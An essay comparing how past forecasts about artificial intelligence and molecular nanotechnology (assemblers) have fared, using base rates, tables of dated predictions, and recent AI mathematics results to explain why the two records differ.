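A base rate is the share of similar cases that turned out a certain way. It is a useful starting point, but it depends on which cases count as similar. It matters most when the direct evidence is weak. Suppose an experiment's result is three times as likely if a technology will arrive on schedule as if it won't. Someone who initially gave on-time arrival a 14 percent chance should move to about 33 percent, while someone who started at 40 percent should move to 67. If the result is a hundred times as likely, they end up much closer together, at 94 and 99 percent.

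Forecasts about computing have done well and forecasts about physical technologies have done worse, but this is weak evidence that predictions of general AI will fare better than predictions of molecular manufacturing. Many of the successful computing forecasts extended a trend that was already under way, such as cheaper communication, and a machine with no working predecessor has no such trend to extend. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007) is also inconclusive, because it finds that some manufacturing technologies since 1950 disappointed and others greatly exceeded expectations.

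Most of these hit rates also combine errors about whether something will happen with errors about when. Albright's scale has separate grades for "Not Yet" and "just wrong", but he counted a forecast that averaged either one as a miss. His result therefore doesn't mean that the other 55 percent of Kahn and Wiener's innovations were impossible.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. *Futurism's Track Record*, based on a reading of many old forecasts, gives a similar impression that futurists who respect known physics tend to be right about what is feasible but too optimistic about dates. Fye and colleagues, however, found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. These findings may not conflict, because nobody can measure how much too early a forecast was until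 the event happens.

Even a single forecaster's predictions can be less accurate for more distant dates, which is a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts. Karnofsky summarizes gradings of the predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of those for 2009 were true as false, but among those for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

These studies mostly graded predictions that something would happen. None gathered a full set of expert claims that something was impossible and counted how many held up. Another reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested checking what skeptics had said at the time and whether their reasons proved correct. Until someone does this on a large scale, nobody can say how often scientists are right when they call a machine impossible.

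## How forecasts about AI and nanotechnology have fared

Forecasts with deadlines go back to the 1950s for AI and the 1980s for molecular manufacturing, so many of the deadlines had passed by December 2026. Scoring favors the doubters in one respect, because a claim that something will never happen can be proved wrong only by somebody doing it, whereas a forecast with a deadline fails if it hasn't happened by then.

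### Dates for the first assembler

Readers differ on when Drexler's 1986 book predicted that molecular assemblers would arrive. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, he predicted them within 30 years, or by 2016. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book for Technology Review, took the estimate to be under fifty years, which would put the deadline in 2036. Drexler's forecast about computing was more accurate. He expected a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, and the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991.

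Drexler later made a more specific prediction, recorded by Elon University. He said in Wired in 1993 that by around 2015 devices would shrink to molecular size and a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. The fastest computer of 1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would do 6 × 10¹⁶ a second. Phones are still thousands of times slower than that.

In 1994 he advised anyone counting on the benefits of nanotechnology to plan on 20 years, and anyone worried that a competitor would get it first to plan on 10. These were safety margins rather than forecasts, but both periods had ended by the time the Foresight Institute recalled the advice in about 2018, and the Institute conceded that there was no sign of anyone being close.

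In 1995 Wired asked five researchers when the first molecular assembler would appear. Smalley gave the earliest date, 2000. The chemist Robert Birge said 2005, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall 2010, Drexler 2015 and the materials scientist Donald Brenner 2025. Smalley's answer is surprising because by 2001 he was calling self-copying nanobots "simply not possible in our world", though he may have had a less demanding machine in mind in 1995.

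Freitas and Merkle forecast the first assembler or nanofactory for 2015 to 2019, by analogy with larger machines. The first hand-operated self-copying machine, a set of blocks from 1957, came 45 years before the first fully automatic one. They added the same 45 years to 1970 and 1974, when biologists had put together living amoebas by hand from parts of other amoebas. But a single interval between two large machines is a poor guide to any other interval, and an amoeba made from living parts is not an early version of an assembler. Their forecast that someone would build an artificial bacterium within a decade did better. In 2010 Craig Venter's team made a genome chemically and put it into a bacterial cell, which then grew and divided, although the rest of the cell was natural.

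Others were just as hopeful. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected "full-scale nanotechnology" in the 2020s, and two years later he named 2025 as the most likely year for its debut. Treder (2006), in *Predicting the Future*, reported that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group concerned with the technology's social effects, expected molecular manufacturing to arrive "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020".

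Jones replied to such timetables in the discussion below *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, writing that a timeline of 15 years was "simply not credible", whether or not the technology turned out to be feasible.

| Who | Year | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired's five researchers | 1995 | First assembler between 2000 and 2025 | All five wrong |
| Smalley | 2001 | Self-copying mechanical nanobots are impossible | Nobody has built one |
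| Kurzweil | 2003 | Full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s | No sign of it, with three years left |
| Freitas and Merkle | 2004 | First assembler from 2015 to 2019 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Debut most likely in 2025 | Wrong |
| Jones | 2005 | Not within 15 years | Right |
| Treder | 2006 | Almost certain by 2020 | Wrong |

The dates that optimists predicted have proved very inaccurate. Treder's group made a worse mistake than Brenner, because a forecast that something will "almost certainly" happen should rarely fail through bad luck. Jones deserves more credit than Smalley, because Jones's claim had a time limit and could have been proved wrong.

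### Wrong dates and wrong physics

None of these missed dates shows that an assembler would break a law of nature. According to *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler's conclusions would be consistent with technology taking a few more centuries to reach the limits he describes at its present rate of growth, or millennia if growth slowed tenfold.

A missed date can still be evidence about feasibility, depending on how closely the forecaster tied the two together. Suppose someone was 90 percent sure in 2006 that assemblers were feasible, and 95 percent sure that, if so, one would exist by 2020. When 2020 passed without one, that person's confidence in feasibility should have fallen to 31 percent:

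(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 0.31

Someone equally sure of feasibility who gave only a 10 percent chance of success by 2020 should still be 89 percent sure after that date passed without it. A believer can therefore still think the technology is feasible, but has to admit to knowing little about when it will arrive rather than simply move the date. Kurzweil's latest book puts atom-by-atom placement around the 2030s, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*. The Foresight Institute itself wondered whether the technology "always appears to be about 20 years in the future".

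The skeptics' record on the physics is mixed. Smalley's prediction of "never" has held so far, but the CBN experiments refuted his main reason for it by showing that a tool can place carbon and let go of it. Nobody has yet tested Jones's objections about friction, vibration and shape in a working machine.

In a comment on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a reader with a doctorate in scanning tunneling microscopy made a more specific prediction. He wrote that building structures of more than 200 atoms one atom at a time was a dead end, and compared it to shuffling cards with a robot made of Jell-O. He said that atoms stick to the wrong things and that a molecular ratchet sometimes runs backward. Another reader compared this objection to an early ironworker insisting that lumpy iron could never make a gear. That reader answered that driving the ratchet with 20 times the thermal energy would cut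 the chance of a reversal to about two in a billion (e⁻²⁰).

The first reader replied that people are never guaranteed a moment of insight that tells them whether they face an engineering problem or a fundamental limit. That seems right, and it explains why the argument has lasted so long. His figure of 200 atoms gives experimenters a target, but CBN's carbon patterns are still far smaller, so his prediction is untested.

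### AI's early optimists and critics

AI's founders were as overconfident as the advocates of assemblers. Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry* recounts that the 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field claimed ten people could make significant progress in two months. In 1957 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. That year the mathematician I. J. Good thought a machine far more intelligent than any person would probably exist before 2000. Marvin Minsky, one of the workshop's organizers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

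The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He argued that early successes on narrow tasks would not extend to ordinary intelligence, because people notice what matters in a situation without following explicit rules or checking everything else. He was largely right about the rule-based programs of his time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) judged his paper remarkably prescient. But his argument was weaker against programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people.

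The CYC project bears out his criticism. From 1984 its staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and its leader, Douglas Lenat, expected it to reach human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. Kassan quotes Lenat's main co-worker, R. V. Guha, who left in 1994 and said the team had been "killing ourselves trying to create a pale shadow of what had been promised".

Kassan's article appeared in Skeptic magazine in 2006 and called human-level AI a "mirage". He was right that past forecasts had failed, but his explanation was wrong. He calculated that a program with one line of code for each connection in the human cortex would be 25 million times longer than Microsoft Windows, and gave such a project practically no chance of success. He considered that the program might be simple and the complexity might lie in the data, but dismissed the distinction as unimportant. It turned out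 to be crucial, because the program that trains a neural network can be quite short, and the training sets billions of connection strengths that nobody has to write. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion of them.

Kassan also thought that language had so far been an insurmountable barrier. In one of his examples, a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they feared violence". "They" refers to the committee, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the group. Kassan argued that no program could work this out without a store of knowledge about committees and marches. By 2019 neural networks were getting about 90 percent of such sentences right. They had presumably picked up the knowledge from text, so Kassan was right that the task requires it but overestimated how hard it would be to supply.

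Kassan ended by comparing AI with flight. Fifty years after the Wright brothers, airlines were flying passengers around the world, while fifty years of AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures". This comparison counts flight from a working airplane in 1903, but AI from a workshop whose organizers had only a proposal. It leaves out the centuries people spent trying to fly before 1903.

Two forecasts from 1997 show that errors went both ways. Moravec expected computer hardware to match the brain in the 2020s, a forecast Kassan considered science fiction. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single advanced chip now exceeds that, although his estimate may be wrong. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go.

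| Who | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon | 1957 | Computer chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Not yet |
| Good | 1965 | Far-beyond-human AI probably before 2000 | Wrong |
| Minsky | 1967 | AI substantially solved within a generation | Wrong |
| Lenat | 1980s | CYC has human-level knowledge by 2001 | Wrong |
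| Moravec | 1997 | Hardware matches the brain in the 2020s | Right, by his estimate of the brain |
| Hut | 1997 | Perhaps a century before computers win at Go | AlphaGo beat a top player in 2016 |

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Over a third of them, whenever they were made, put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. This suggests that people chose a comfortable distance rather than calculating a date. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this was a mistake. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported in 2016 that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how people made their predictions, and they agreed with the correction.

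### Mathematics ahead of schedule

In recent years AI has often beaten the forecasts, most clearly in mathematics. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI scores on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best program at the time got about 7 percent right. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by 2025, but the best score in June 2022 was 50.3 percent.

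Forecasters were also slow to expect AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts gave 8.6 percent and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave 2.3 percent. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

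Events with an 8 percent probability happen about one time in twelve, so one surprise doesn't prove that the forecast was foolish. But Yudkowsky's 16 percent was about seven times the superforecasters' figure, so the result favors his view over theirs by about seven to one. Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests through 2025, and both gold-winning systems failed on the last problem. Within a year, in July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

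In late 2026, AI went well beyond contest problems, which have known answers. A proof made with AI in November settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that are equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar described that work in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Newell and Simon's forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem had arguably come true in 1996, when a program settled a question in algebra from the 1930s, and the 2026 results fulfil it beyond dispute.

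Computer scientists had long assumed it was impossible to do much better than about n² steps when searching a list of n numbers for three that add up to zero. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, based on a proof from an internal Anthropic model. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even ignoring any extra overhead. But researchers had used the assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too, and those arguments now need another basis.

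Some recent AI forecasts were too optimistic. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, and in 2020 it had none. Mathematics is also unusually favorable to AI, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. AI may not be as far ahead of schedule at jobs where the work is harder to check.

### Forecasts not yet due

Current estimates for general AI range from about a year to several decades, partly because they refer to different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) polled experts and superforecasters in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave his estimate on November 25, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Two days later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave his estimate in a debate on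 Patel's podcast.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | The same | Median 2047 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
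| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Legg's milestone is much easier than the panel's, because an AI could match a typical person at most mental tasks and still do worse than the best tenth of lawyers or architects. The panel's dates are also conditional on the milestone coming this century, and allowing for the chance that it doesn't would make them later. But the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which might have made its dates earlier. Its medians are 21 and 24 years away, within the 15-to-25-year range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular. This is a reason to ask how the panelists arrived at these dates, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

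Legg has changed his mind less than most. He had already centered his forecast on 2028 by 2011. Kurzweil has also kept to an old date, telling Science Friday that he still expected AI to pass the Turing test in 2029. In that test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time in five-minute tests. Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the question calls for two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. Business Standard quotes a claim in his latest book that by 2029 AI will be better than all humans in "every skill possessed ...", a far higher target than the Turing test.

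### Why the two records differ

Kurzweil forecast both technologies in much the same way, by extending exponential trends in computing and miniaturization. His date for AI still looks reasonable, but his date for nanotechnology doesn't. One likely reason is that AI benefited directly from the growth in computing power, since neural networks get better with more computation. In the miniaturization trend in his 2003 essay, the size of parts shrank fourfold every decade. Chipmakers have kept shrinking parts, but they do it by printing finer patterns on silicon, which doesn't provide a tool for placing molecules.

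The contrast is also smaller than it seems, because much of AI's success has been in reaching intermediate goals such as chess, Go and olympiad medals, whereas most nanotechnology forecasts were only about the finished machine. Judged by its final goal, AI's record is poor too, since machines still can't do all the work that Simon expected of them by 1985. The fairest counterpart to a chess victory might be CBN's placement of carbon, but none of these forecasters predicted a date for it.

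Advocates of assemblers usually blame a lack of money. Freitas and Merkle thought the schedule depended far more on budgets than on technical difficulty. Funding was certainly small. One reader of Jones's blog put the initial funding for the Battelle and Foresight roadmap at $250,000. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found only a few small non-profits working explicitly on the subject and little explicit attention from academics.

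Jones thought this explanation reversed cause and effect. Money for basic nanoscience was available, he wrote, but very few scientists applied to work on molecular manufacturing because very few thought it had "the remotest chance of working". He pointed out that several hundred people were working on DNA nanotechnology because they found the first results promising, even though it had no grand national program and no prospect of early profits. A reader replied that those researchers were using tools developed with the billions spent on sequencing the human genome, and that molecular manufacturing was a risky career choice for a scientist.

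AI's history partly supports Jones. The neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012 ran on two graphics cards made for video games, and the enormous investments in AI came afterwards. But video-game players had paid for the development of those cards, so AI did benefit from a great deal of money spent for other purposes.

Useful intermediate products probably mattered more than the size of any one grant. A program that translates badly is still useful, and so is a slightly better one. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* argues that investors avoided assemblers because the research might take 10 to 20 years and the profits would be hard to keep. People would use the first assemblers partly to build better ones, so a latecomer might overtake the pioneers, as Microsoft and Apple overtook earlier makers of operating systems. The essay suggests that only a government effort like the Manhattan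 Project could have met Drexler's predicted date, and that the United States had lost the ability to run one by the 1970s. This is conjecture, and one reader thought the simpler explanation was that Drexler had underestimated the basic science.

AI also had the advantage of faster feedback. A programmer can test a change on thousands of problems overnight and copy the improved version at almost no cost. CBN's researchers need a fresh tool molecule for every transfer, so their trials are much slower and each mistake takes longer to find, whatever the budget. The slow pace is not evidence of how many mistakes remain or whether some can't be fixed.

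The weight of each cause is a guess, because nobody knows what would have happened with more money for assemblers or less for AI. Drexler's factory may also be harder to build than AI, or its design might never work well. The next few years at CBN should provide a partial test, since the company now has funding and working tools. If money was the main obstacle, its list of reliable reactions should grow quickly.
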